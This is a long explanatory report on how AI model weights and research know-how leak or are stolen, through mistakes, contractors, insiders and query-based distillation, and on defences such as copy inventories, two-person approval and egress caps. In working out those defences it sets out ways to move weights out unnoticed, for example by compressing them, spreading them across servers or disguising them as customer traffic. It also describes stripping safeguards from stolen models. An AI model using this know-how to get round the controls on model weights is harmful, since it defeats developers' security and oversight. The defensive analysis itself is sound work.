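# Disclosure of a model's parameters through mistakes, outside parties and query access, and how to prevent it

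## What a model's internals are and how they become known to outsiders

A trained AI model is a program whose behaviour comes from numbers that nobody wrote by hand. A very small model might predict the price of a house as *a* times its floor area plus *b*. Training adjusts *a* and *b* until the formula fits a list of past sales, and whoever knows the two final values has the whole model. A large language model works on the same principle with billions of numbers, sometimes more than a trillion. It converts text into numbers, combines them with its stored numbers through a long series of multiplications and additions, and produces a score for each possible next piece of text. Developers call the stored numbers either parameters or weights.

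Parameters are useless without the model's architecture, which is the plan for combining them. It specifies the number of layers of calculation, the width of each layer and the order of operations. Together, the parameters, the architecture and the settings for running them make up the model's internals. During training, which can take months, developers save the parameters to disk at intervals, so that they lose hours of work in a crash rather than the whole run. Each saved file is called a checkpoint. A late checkpoint can be nearly as good as the finished model, and further training for particular uses produces more files. A developer therefore usually holds many files of a model's weights, several of which would be useful to a thief.

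Most people who use a commercial model never have access to any of these files. They have query access, which means they send text over the internet to computers that the developer controls, and those computers run the model and send back an answer. Programs do the same through an application programming interface (API). The parameters stay on the computers the developer controls, and the developer can log requests, refuse some of them and close accounts.

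### The size of the file

For a model with *N* parameters, each stored in *b* bits, the arithmetic is short:

$$\text{size in bytes} = \frac{N \times b}{8}$$

One trillion parameters stored at 8 bits each take up 1 terabyte. At 4 bits they take up half that, and at 16 bits twice as much. Developers often round parameters to fewer bits to make a model cheaper to run, though this reduces its quality somewhat. A thief can do the same to shrink the file before moving it. A terabyte fits on a portable drive and takes about two and a quarter hours to send over a connection of one gigabit per second.

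*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), the most detailed public framework for the problem, treats this bulk as an advantage for the defender. The largest models take up terabytes, and RAND, an American research organisation, reasons that a transfer of that size is easier to notice or block than the theft of a document. The advantage is smaller for smaller models, since eight billion parameters at 4 bits take up only 4 gigabytes, about as much as a film. Size doesn't protect the architecture, which RAND considers harder to secure than the weights because many more employees need to know it and an engineer can memorise it.

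### Four things an outsider may obtain

The following cases leave a model's owner in very different positions, though news reports tend to call any of them a stolen model.

An outsider may obtain only the use of a model. Someone with a stolen password or access key can query it at the owner's expense, and criminals resell such access, a trade known as LLMjacking. 林 (2026), in *警惕AI資安風險*, relayed an estimate from Google's threat-intelligence researchers that the fraudulent charges can reach $100,000 in a day. The access ends when the owner cancels the key, and the intruder keeps only the answers already received.

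Those answers can be valuable because they can be used to copy the model's behaviour. Shepard and Eastland explain in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing* that in distillation, a developer uses the outputs of a parent model as training data for a student model. The student has its own parameters, with different values, and resembles the parent mainly on the kinds of question that the developer asked. The parent's owner can cut off further queries but cannot control the student. American officials accuse Chinese companies of doing this on a large scale, and China denies that its developers have used distillation unfairly. In a joint committee report of 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) attributes much of China's apparent progress to "capabilities extracted from American models". Here "extracted" refers to capabilities, whereas parameter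 extraction means computing a model's actual parameter values from its answers.

The third thing outsiders can gain is information about a model, including its architecture, training methods, source code and internal documents. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) covers the most valuable part of this information, the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better. Some of it can leak through a brief conversation or a glance at a screen. A rival who learns these techniques saves research time but still has to assemble the data and pay for the training. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

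Whoever obtains the parameters skips all of that. RAND names only two other things the holder needs, which are computing power to run the model and the architecture. RAND put the cost of the computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and the holder may be able to infer the architecture from the structure of the weights. A trillion-parameter model needs a server with several specialised processors, which a company or a state can rent or buy.

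The holder can then run the model unseen, retrain it and remove its safeguards. Users of openly published ("open-weight") models can do the same with permission. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, the security researcher Justin Cappos calls the safeguards on such models "effectively meaningless" because the user can bypass them. The article also reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, discovered that some customers were using Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, and banned them. Anthropic could do this because Claude runs on a closed system that it oversees. A ban would not have stopped those customers from using the model if they had had the file on their own machines.

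An owner also cannot recall a parameter file once it is public. A leaked password stops working when its owner changes it, because a computer under the owner's control checks it at each use. But a parameter file runs without contacting anyone, every copy is as good as the original, and any holder can make more. The owner can ask websites to remove copies or sue people who distribute them, but this affects only the copies it finds. It can also train a better model, which in time makes the leaked one less interesting but no less capable. RAND concludes that securing particular copies of a model has no value once the model is publicly available. Almost all the protective effort therefore has to come before the first disclosure.

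### ENISA's definition and a gap in its tables

The term "model disclosure" comes from *Securing Machine Learning Algorithms* (2021), a report by ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency. ENISA reviewed more than 200 documents and interviewed its expert group, then listed six main threats to machine-learning systems and seven narrower ones beneath them, including model disclosure. It defines model disclosure as a leak of the model's internals, meaning its parameter values, and says the leak can result from human error or from a contract with a third party whose security is too weak. ENISA lists the threat at every stage from designing the model to monitoring the finished system.

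ENISA lists query attacks separately, under the name "oracle". The attacker sends carefully chosen inputs and infers something about the model or its training data from the outputs. With the house-price formula, the prices at two different floor areas are enough to determine *a* and *b* exactly. Each answer from a large language model reveals far less. ENISA acknowledges in a footnote that oracle attacks could be counted as a form of disclosure, and explains that it kept them apart to do justice to both. The separation also makes practical sense, because securing the parameter file does not stop an attacker who uses only the answers that the owner has agreed to supply.

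ENISA's definition of model disclosure is better than the tables meant to apply it. For each threat, ENISA lists the weaknesses that allow it, and an annex matches each weakness with a remedy. One listed weakness, "Contract with a low security third party", is nearly the wording of the definition, yet ENISA maps it to two other threats, the compromise of an application's components and the failure or malfunction of the application, and not to model disclosure. The only two weaknesses listed under model disclosure itself are too much available information about the model and too much information in its outputs. The broader heading of "model or data disclosure" adds poor management of access rights, weak protection of components and unprotected data in test environments. These additions cover ordinary mistakes reasonably well, but they don't cover careless contractors.

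This matters to anyone who uses the tables as intended, by looking up a threat to find its remedies. That reader would publish less about the model, limit its outputs and tighten access rights, but would not find ENISA's advice on suppliers. That advice, which includes writing security into contracts and reviewing third parties' services, is elsewhere in the same annexes. The omission looks like an oversight, because the definition explicitly mentions the contractor. ENISA also acknowledges that nobody had tested its recommended controls in depth or standardised how to apply them.

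### RAND's five security levels

RAND's 2024 framework starts from the attacker. It lists 38 attack vectors, or distinct ways to get at the weights, in nine categories that range from running unauthorised code to bribery and armed break-in. Several need little skill and closely match ENISA's concerns: a wrong configuration, an extra and less secure copy of the data, exposed credentials, and a vendor with access to information. The list also includes extraction and distillation through queries. RAND therefore covers contractors, whom ENISA's tables leave out, and it calls for a review of vendors' and suppliers' security from the second of its five levels upwards.

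Each level takes its definition from the class of attacker it should withstand.

| Level | Attackers it should withstand | A measure that first appears at this level |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted attacks by more experienced hackers | Each person or program gets only the access its task requires |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic, moderate-effort attacks | Weights stay on servers, never on staff devices |
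| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Authorised staff reach the weights only through software that hinders copying |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | Hardware limits how fast data can leave the weight store |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights not in production use sit on a completely isolated network |

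Each level includes the requirements of the levels below it. SL3 requires two independent layers of security, SL4 requires four, and SL5 requires eight. RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably take help from the national security community.

These are expert judgements, not measurements. RAND interviewed 32 people, including eight senior security staff from leading AI companies and six government specialists. It asked how likely, on a scale from 1 to 5, a single operation by each class of attacker would be to carry out each attack against an average technology company with only basic defences. RAND then assigned each protective measure to the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 on the relevant attack, and made adjustments after further consultation. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed fundamentally about the highest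 levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold against everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a leading state. They also disagreed about how many people may have access to the weights. Some insisted on a few dozen at most, while others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

The threat model for SL2 leaves out insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. A developer that meets SL2 can therefore claim little protection against its own staff, or against a contractor with the same permissions. Under the scheme, strength in one area also does not make up for a gap in another. RAND gives the example of a company that has otherwise comprehensive security but keeps less secure copies of its weights, which an attacker can steal instead.

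RAND appears to have left the levels unchanged since. A revision in June 2024 corrected formatting, added acknowledgements and made one addition to an appendix. The 2026 report on algorithmic insights extends the earlier work with 44 attack vectors and a parallel set of five levels for knowledge. RAND considers knowledge far harder to contain than weights because a company cannot gather it in one place. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), a design for buildings where trained models could run under SL5 protection, keeps the 2024 scale.

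Other groups have concentrated on the top level, SL5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) turns RAND's outline into a detailed standard, starting with measures that take years to arrange, such as construction and hardware purchases. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, more than 50 participants, including decision-makers from AI laboratories, are working on a roadmap and standard. Nevo, RAND's lead author, proposes a national programme to reach SL5 in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, and adds that AI models will increasingly strengthen less well-resourced attackers. If he is right, stopping a group of attackers now in the table's SL2 row may later require SL3 defences.

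### How often parameters are known to have been stolen

Few leaks of leading models' weights are publicly known. In 2024 RAND counted at least one case, "and arguably two", in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, and cited press reports on Meta's LLaMA and on a model from the French company Mistral. The list had hardly grown by the autumn of 2026. On 30 September that year Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House of Representatives' select committee on China, wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. He asked for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to gain illegal access to their weights, and for a description of their defences. Alper's *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, a Reuters story on the letters, contrasted the many reported cases of distillation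 with the few known cases of stolen weights. The companies did not immediately answer Reuters, and no reply to Khanna appears to have become public by late November.

The short list of known thefts could mean that few have occurred, but it could as easily mean that few were discovered or announced. A thief who copies a file leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice. Many of the national security experts whom RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. At least one company has acted as though the danger were serious. According to Таралеж's *Anthropic повече от месец е спряла обучението на нов модел*, a Bulgarian summary of a Reuters story, Anthropic disclosed in its October filing for a stock-market listing that it had halted the initial training of a new top-tier model for more than a month to strengthen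 its protection against theft of parameters and other intellectual property. The halt is evidence that the company was concerned about theft, but not that a theft had occurred.

The closest thing to a new case came from a supplier, Fireworks AI, which provides the infrastructure on which other companies run models and has more than 10,000 customers. On 6 October 2026, it discovered that someone was using its internal credentials without permission. In its first notice, the company reported no sign of access to customers' models or datasets. On 24 October, an intruder got in by another route. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, describes how the attacker went through a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines, reached the company's development systems and ran an unauthorised workload there.

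Fireworks updated its notice on 9 November and, according to 林, now acknowledged that some customers' incomplete model weights had been accessed. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* (2026), which relays Bloomberg's reporting, lists "partially created" models among the data and links them to the earlier of the two breaches. Greig mentions datasets and "other AI-related data" but not weights.

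As 林 and UNN describe it, this largely fits ENISA's 2021 definition of model disclosure, because the parameters belonged to the customers and the weak point was a company they had hired. How serious it was depends on what "incomplete" means. Checkpoints from unfinished training runs might work quite well, while fragments of a file would probably be useless on their own. If the customers had been adapting openly published models, as users of such services often do, the intruders gained only the adaptations, since anyone could already download the rest.

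## Finding every copy and limiting who can reach it

An access rule protects only the copies it covers, so the first step is to list every file that holds the model. This is hard because a single model soon exists as a hundred copies or more, and software creates many of them without anyone deciding to make them.

### An inventory for an invented developer

Larkfield is an invented company with 400 employees and one main model with a trillion parameters. It has decided that the model needs SL3 protection, RAND's security level for withstanding cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders. This is its first inventory.

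| Copies | Owner | Location | Who can read them | Level required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 early training checkpoints, 2 TB each | Training team | Storage beside the training cluster | Training jobs, 14 engineers | SL2 |
| 20 late training checkpoints, 2 TB each | Training team | Storage beside the training cluster | Training jobs, 14 engineers | SL3 |
| Finished model at 16 bits, 2 TB | Release manager | Central weight store | Release job, 4 engineers | SL3 |
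| 2 compressed copies at 8 and 4 bits, 1 TB and 0.5 TB | Serving team | Central weight store | Conversion job, 6 engineers | SL3 |
| 9 fine-tuned variants, 1 TB each | Product teams | Central weight store | 35 engineers | SL3 |
| 12 backups, 2 TB each | Infrastructure team | A second data centre | Backup software, 5 administrators | SL3 |
| 3 test copies at 4 bits, 0.5 TB each | Evaluation team | General research cluster | All 140 researchers | SL3 |
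| 100 serving copies at 8 bits, 1 TB each | Operations team | Two cloud providers | Serving program, 11 engineers on call | SL3 |

That makes 157 copies of one model. The level in the last column depends on what a thief could do with the file, regardless of how Larkfield uses it. A backup runs as well as the original, so it needs the same protection even if nobody has opened it for a year. A 4-bit copy is a quarter of the size of the finished model, which makes it the most convenient one to steal. Larkfield accepts SL2 for the early checkpoints because a model that has seen only a little of its training data can't do much, although the files still reveal the architecture. Some of the nine variants may need more than SL3. If one is a version without safety training, which evaluators use to test the worst the model could do, its theft would be more dangerous than the theft of the product.

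The test copies are the problem in this table. At SL3, authorised staff should reach the weights only through software that hinders copying, but 140 researchers can open these files directly, so a thief would target them first. The simplest remedy is to delete the three copies and have the evaluation team send its questions to the serving cluster. Larkfield should also check whether anyone still needs the files listed in the other rows.

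The list is also incomplete. Larkfield compiled it by asking each team what it keeps, which finds the copies people made on purpose but misses those that software makes automatically. A serving machine may keep a model on its local disk long after the company has retired it. Storage systems often retain old versions of a file after someone deletes it, in case the deletion was a mistake. A program that crashes may write its whole memory to disk for engineers to study, and if it was running the model, that file will contain the weights. Engineers also often package a program with everything it needs to run. A serving program's package can include the model, and it is then stored in a software library that every developer in the company can read.

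Copies of a model's parameters can end up in a personal folder when someone saves a checkpoint there before a deadline, or leave the organization when someone sends old hardware for disposal with the disks still inside. Fine-tuning can also produce an adapter, a small file that holds only the changes to a model. Anyone who already has the base model needs only the adapter to reproduce the fine-tuned version, yet a file of a few hundred megabytes looks harmless among terabytes of others.

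Searching for stray copies by hash, a short code computed from a file's contents that changes if any bit of the file changes, finds only exact duplicates. It would miss the 4-bit copy because its contents differ from those of the 16-bit original. Searching by size works better if it adds up whole folders, since developers usually split a large model into many files of a few gigabytes each. Checking the access logs is better still. Every compressed copy or variant began with a program reading an earlier copy, so Larkfield can check where each program that read the model over the past year wrote its output. This only works if the logs go back far enough, and it can't trace copies made outside Larkfield's own systems.

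### Limits on who can read the file

Under role-based access, an administrator assigns permissions to jobs rather than to individuals. At Larkfield, an evaluator may send the model questions and a serving engineer may restart the program that runs it, but neither role includes permission to read the file. Under the rule of least privilege, each role gets only the permissions its task requires. The main drawback is delay, because people whose work falls between two roles have to ask for access and wait for an answer.

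Roles tend to widen over time. An administrator extends one to get a stuck project moving and never narrows it, and people who change teams keep their old permissions. Programs have roles too, often broader than any employee's. Backup software, for example, has to read everything. Regular reviews catch some of these excess permissions but do little to limit administrators, who can usually grant themselves any role.

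Approval by two people deals with part of that problem, because nobody then has standing access. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), which describes the security around the Claude Opus 4 model, gives a concrete version. An employee who needs the weights must prove their identity with a physical security key, state a reason and get a second party's authorisation at the time of the request. The permission then expires by itself. (AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3, is Anthropic's own grade of protection and is separate from RAND's SL3.)

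A thief who takes over one account under this scheme can file a request but cannot open the file. Suppose an attacker has a 1 in 50 chance of capturing any given account. If captures were independent, the chance of getting both the requester's and the approver's accounts would be 1 in 2,500. They aren't independent, since the same fraudulent email can fool both people, so the true chance is somewhere between 1 in 2,500 and 1 in 50. Approvers who see thirty requests a week, nearly all of them legitimate, will also tire and stop reading the reasons. And because a model can fail at three in the morning, companies usually keep an emergency route around the approval, which an attacker can use too. Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its remaining tasks.

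A program or person proves its right to read a file with a credential, in effect a long password. A copy forgotten in a piece of code stays dangerous until the credential expires, so a short-lived credential, which might last an hour, is safer than one that works for years. However, jobs that run for weeks must keep renewing short-lived credentials, and both the company and its attackers come to depend on the service that issues them. Expiry also doesn't limit how much a thief can take while a stolen credential still works. In an hour, a connection of 10 gigabits per second, common in data centres, can move 4.5 terabytes, more than twice the size of Larkfield's finished model.

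Encryption protects the stored file when a separate system holds the key, because a program that needs the model must then be authorized by both systems. Someone who steals a disk or a backup gets only unreadable data, and so does a storage administrator who has no access to the keys. If Larkfield destroys a key, every file that depends on it becomes useless, including copies that the inventory missed. Losing a key by accident has the same effect, so the keys need backups, which must also be protected. The weights have to be in readable form when the processor computes with them. Anyone who controls the serving machine at that moment can read them from its memory, unless the machine has a trusted execution environment, an area of the processor that even the machine's operator can't access.

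Most employees need only the model's answers, which serving software can provide without giving them access to the file. In plans from October 2024 that remain on its policy page, Anthropic (2026) said it would give researchers "robust, user-friendly tooling without direct access to model weights". At Larkfield, this one change would remove all 140 researchers from the list of people who can read the file.

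This arrangement makes work harder for researchers who study the model's inner workings, because an engineer has to build a software function for every measurement they want. Some of those functions are dangerous. If one returns any block of weights a researcher requests, it could be used to slowly download the whole file. Many researchers also want to run their own code on the same machine as the model for speed, but that code may be able to read the weights from memory. Larkfield would have to isolate that code and cap how much each function returns.

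All five limits depend on the programs that enforce them. An engineer who can change the serving program without review can add a line that writes the weights somewhere else, and permissions won't prevent this because the program must be allowed to read the weights. Anthropic therefore required additional reviews for some changes to the relevant code, a cryptographic signature on every change, and named owners for critical parts. It also restricted employees' devices to approved software, which stops much of the ordinary malware that would otherwise steal a legitimate user's session.

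### A cap on outgoing data

Suppose an intruder has got past all of this and is reading the file. It still has to leave the building. For a file of *S* bytes and a connection that carries *r* bits per second, the transfer takes

$$t = \frac{8S}{r}$$

seconds. An egress limit, which caps the rate at which data can leave a protected network, makes *r* small.

| Outgoing limit | 1 TB (a trillion parameters at 8 bits) | 0.5 TB (the same model at 4 bits) |
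|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 1.1 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | 4.6 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 46 days |

Compression halves every figure, so a defender should plan with the right-hand column.

A limit of 1 megabit per second on outgoing traffic would be too low to serve Larkfield's customers. Suppose its 100 servers together produce an average of a million tokens per second. A token of English text is about 4 bytes, so the answers alone take up 32 megabits per second, before any formatting. A 1-megabit cap would allow only about 31,000 tokens per second, some 3% of what customers request. The cap has to be at least as high as peak legitimate traffic. If the peak is twice the average, Larkfield has to allow 64 megabits per second, and half of that is unused at average load. An intruder who uses only the unused half can move 1 terabyte in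 2.9 days without slowing service for any customer. Models that produce images or audio need far more outgoing capacity, so an intruder could move more data unnoticed.

Larkfield can slow an intruder further by dividing the cap equally among its 100 servers. If each server may send only 0.64 megabits per second, an intruder who controls one has 0.32 megabits per second to spare and needs 289 days to send the terabyte. An intruder who controls all 100 can send a hundredth of the file from each, which brings the time back to 2.9 days. Per-server limits therefore work well against an intruder who controls only a few servers and poorly against one who has taken over the system that manages them.

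An intruder might also disguise the weights as answers sent to an ordinary customer account. An account that receives 100 tokens, or 400 bytes, per second would need 79 years to receive a terabyte. A thousand accounts would need 29 days. Limits on each customer therefore help only if the company also notices when a thousand new customers behave alike.

The central weight store serves no customers, so it can have a much tighter cap, except for deliveries of new models to Larkfield's two cloud providers. Those deliveries need at least one route out of the store that can carry terabytes quickly. An intruder would most like to use that route, so it needs a fixed list of destinations and approval by two people for each delivery.

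When Anthropic introduced its egress limits in May 2025, it described them as preliminary and experimental and gave no figure for the rate. It expected that the limits would eventually become low enough to make it very difficult to steal the weights without being detected first, even from systems that an attacker had otherwise largely compromised. The company said that setting a limit had already improved its ability to detect and respond to intrusions, because it had to find out what data was leaving its systems and why. It also said it might eventually move the weights to networks with no outside connection.

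A cap delays theft but doesn't prevent it, so the ninety-three days help only if somebody monitors the traffic during them. An intruder with administrative control may be able to lift a limit enforced only in software, which is one reason RAND recommends hardware limits at SL4 in its framework. Network limits also don't stop someone from carrying the parameters out on a portable drive.

### Employees who already have access

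Most of these measures assume that the attacker starts without permission. Anthropic's account is unusually clear about how far its claims cover attackers who already have it. The company reported more than 100 new security controls, with 5.2% of its staff in security and related roles. It aimed to be highly protected against attempted theft by criminal groups, terrorist organisations, corporate spies and "basic insiders", among others, but excluded "sophisticated insiders" and states that target the company specifically.

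The definitions that Anthropic quotes from its policy classify insiders by access, not skill. A basic insider has neither lasting nor temporary access to the systems that process the weights. A sophisticated insider has lasting access or can request temporary access. The standard therefore covered employees who would have to break in, but not those who already had access or could request it. Anthropic broadened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders on 14 May 2025, the month it activated the standard, and called the change a minor revision. Until then, the policy had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders".

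The revision was significant for anyone judging how well the weights were protected. The exclusion means that Anthropic did not claim its measures would stop these employees, although two-person approval and the egress limits apply especially to them. In its announcement, the company said it would keep working on protection against more sophisticated insiders.

The policy behind the standard has since changed. Anthropic explains that, under its original principle, the company should introduce stricter safeguards, including some against theft of the weights, if a model passed certain capability levels. A complete rewrite in February 2026 introduced "Frontier Safety Roadmaps", which set detailed goals, and "Risk Reports", which quantify the risk from all the company's deployed models. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. It builds on the roadmap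 and the risk reports, provides for external review of the reports and leaves the AI Safety Levels to an appendix of notes. The 2025 account is good evidence of what Anthropic had built by then, but a reader needs the current roadmap and the latest risk report to find out which of those controls the company must still maintain.

OpenAI faced questions in the autumn of 2026 about how much its own staff could access. In a Reuters investigation carried by The Indian Express, five people familiar with the company's practices said that it kept most of its code in a single repository. Anyone with access to the code could see the technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. Much of the research documentation was on GitHub, a code storage service, and Slack, a chat service. Three people also said that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its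 internal tools, which employees often modified for their own use.

OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, that the shared repository contains neither all of its code nor the weights, and that it now reviews its internal tools regularly. These statements don't contradict the complaints, because the five people spoke about code and documents, and Reuters does not report any of them claiming that staff in general could read the weights. But the assurance about the weights rests on the company's word. One of the sources said that in August OpenAI had moved a quarter of its production engineers to improving its security infrastructure, which suggests that management thought there was much to fix.

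The investigation followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, on 9 October. Prosecutors charged him with illegally using an electronic device to intercept conversations. *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device In OpenAI Executive Conference* (Kanchwala, 2026) describes the criminal complaint. On 30 September, OpenAI staff found a recorder hidden in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. The company regularly discussed unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments there. According to the complaint, Alfozan was not authorized to enter the room or take part in meetings there, and he had used an internal tool to ask about buildings, meeting rooms and calendars. Reuters adds that the court filing describes him using an AI tool for employees to find documents about executives' visits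 to Saudi Arabia.

These are allegations, and Alfozan is presumed innocent. His attorney denies any foreign plot, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here’s what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI said it had no indications that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data. If the complaint is right, he was after conversations, so limits on reading the model's file would not have mattered. The limits that did apply were on who could enter a room and what employees could find with an internal search tool, and these were apparently weak.

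The case of Linwei Ding at Google is further along, because a jury has heard the evidence. Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and had access to confidential information about the data centres where the company trains its models. For about a year from May 2022, he copied material to a personal account on Google's own cloud service. He pasted text from source files into a note-taking application on his company laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them. According to ABC News' *Chinese national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google*, which reported the charges, an internal investigator confronted him in December 2023, about nineteen months after the first upload, and he said he had saved the files as evidence of his work.

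The Hacker News' *Ex-Google Engineer Convicted for Stealing 2,000 AI Trade Secrets for China Startup* (2026) reports that the stolen secrets concerned the design of Google's AI chips, the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer, and a specialised network card, but lists no model weights. News reports differ on the quantity. The Hacker News reports more than 2,000 documents, while NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding* reports more than 2,000 pages presented at the trial and more than 1,000 files in the expanded indictment of 2025.

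In January 2026 the jury found Ding guilty of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. In August a judge threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not proved he knew or intended at the time that China's government would benefit (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The theft convictions stood, and on 1 September the judge sentenced him to a day less than twelve months in prison, calling the thefts a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property" (quoted in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*). Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

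An egress limit strict enough to keep someone from copying out a model would not have stopped Ding from taking his files. Even at a generous 1 megabyte per page, 2,000 pages come to 2 gigabytes. A connection capped at 1 megabit per second can carry that in under four and a half hours, and he had about a year. His lawyer argued at the trial that the documents could not have been trade secrets because thousands of employees could open them. "Google chose openness over security", he said. The jury convicted Ding despite the wide access, but that access meant thousands of people could have done the same thing.

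### Why know-how is harder to confine than a file

The Ding and Alfozan cases concern know-how, which RAND calls algorithmic insights, and the plans and engineering around it. Ding did not target a parameter file, and Alfozan is not alleged to have done so. RAND's July 2026 report explains why the measures that work for weights are much less effective for algorithmic insights.

How easily information leaks depends largely on its size. The transformer, the design behind today's large language models, is based on a way of relating each word in a text to the others. An expert can explain this idea in a few minutes, and participants in RAND's workshop pointed out that it could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. A 500-word summary takes up about 3 kilobytes. At the limit of 1 megabit per second, it can be sent in a fortieth of a second, while a terabyte takes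 93 days. RAND found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend, so a company can't count on its best ideas being too large to leak easily.

Knowledge of how the model works is also hard to restrict because many people need it. Larkfield can revoke 140 researchers' access to the weights, because they can do their work by querying the model, but they still need to know how it works to improve it. RAND's SL2 rule that weights stay on servers, not laptops, has no equivalent for knowledge that also exists in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads. Outsiders can sometimes infer a technique from how a released model behaves, and internal controls can't prevent that.

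Several intruders have reached places where such knowledge collects, but none are reported to have obtained weights. In 2023 a hacker took details of OpenAI's GPT-4 model; OpenAI said the hacker had reached only Slack channels open to the whole company. In July 2026, three researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI used an Anthropic model to break into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts, and through them reached internal systems, including the shared code repository. In late October another security firm, Cathedral Systems, said it had gained access to Slack channels where Anthropic's staff discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic's reply, as reported by the Indian Express, mentioned only business contacts and basic user account records.

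Most of the 44 attack vectors in RAND's catalogue come from its earlier list for weights, but six are specific to knowledge. These include drawing information out of employees in conversation, hiring or approaching people who have left, and reading a screen over someone's shoulder. Another is planting material in a model's training data so that the model later reveals what it has learned about the company's methods. The experts thought even amateurs could carry out some of the 44, such as those using exposed passwords, wrong configurations and former employees. They worried most about human intelligence, which ranges from bribery to a friendly chat at a conference. RAND also warns that coding assistants and other internal AI tools with broad access can show employees information they aren't authorised to see. The complaint against Alfozan describes an internal tool in roughly that role.

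RAND's central remedy is compartmentalisation, which means dividing knowledge so that each person holds only a part. Its five levels for insights apply this increasingly strictly.

- The first level adds little to the ordinary security that weights need anyway.
- At the second, teams share sensitive research only with colleagues who need it, and staff get security training.
- The third brings formal compartments with lists of authorised people, controls on copying text and capturing screens, and a ban on personal devices for AI research.
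- The fourth separates compartments by encryption, so that even a privileged user in one cannot read the files of another. It also restricts foreign travel and screens people as they leave secure areas.
- At the fifth, nobody works in more than one of the most sensitive compartments, all work on protected insights happens at approved sites, and the company may house researchers there.

The third level's controls on copying should block, or at least record, Ding's method of pasting source text into notes. Keeping a recorder out of a conference room requires the fourth level, which bans outside devices from secure research areas. Neither level can stop people from taking what they know with them when they resign.

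These levels are expert judgement, like RAND's levels for weights, and come from a workshop and follow-up interviews with 20 people. The participants largely agreed on the first two levels and on the need for compartments. They disagreed about whether protecting a company's insights justifies measures that slow research down. Those who wanted strong security accepted that it would be a heavy burden, and those who stressed the burden did not generally deny the threat. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher quoted by Reuters, thinks AI companies have already chosen speed, because with competition so tense their leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

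Compartments are particularly awkward in AI research because progress often comes from combining ideas from different parts of a project. RAND therefore allows a company to choose separate security levels, such as level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights. Protecting the insights more strongly than the weights would make little sense, because someone who steals the weights can work out some of the techniques used to build the model.

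## Preventing disclosure by mistake

An employee who is allowed to read a file can also publish it by accident. Access limits don't prevent this, because the employee is using permissions the company meant to give them. No public report appears to describe a leading developer releasing a closed model's parameters in this way. But companies have accidentally released drafts, source code, backups and passwords, and a parameter file stored in the same place would have become public too.

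### Storage that is public by default

Anthropic kept the text, images and documents for its website in a content management system, software for publishing web pages. The system made every uploaded file public unless the uploader changed a setting. That default suits files meant for publication, such as logos, but staff also uploaded drafts and didn't change the setting for some of them. These drafts didn't appear on the website, so they looked unpublished, but anyone who knew how to request files from the system could get them without logging in.

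Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model*, reported on 26 March that close to 3,000 unpublished files were open in this way. Alexandre Pauwels, a security researcher at the University of Cambridge, counted them when Fortune magazine asked him to review the material. Many were discarded banners and logos, but others described an unreleased model, now known as Claude Mythos, and a private retreat for European chief executives. Anthropic said the material did not involve its core infrastructure, AI systems, customer data or security architecture, and nobody reported finding parameters. The company closed the access after Fortune alerted it. It blamed "human error in the CMS configuration" and said its own AI tools were not involved.

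That explanation is fair but incomplete, because the system required somebody to remember a setting for every confidential file. If files are private by default, forgetting the setting leaves a public file private instead. For example, a picture fails to load on a web page, somebody complains, and an employee fixes it the same morning. Cloud storage services generally offer stronger protection by letting an administrator block public access for a whole account, so that a wrong setting on a single file has no effect. A developer should block public access to every account that holds weights and keep its public files in a separate account.

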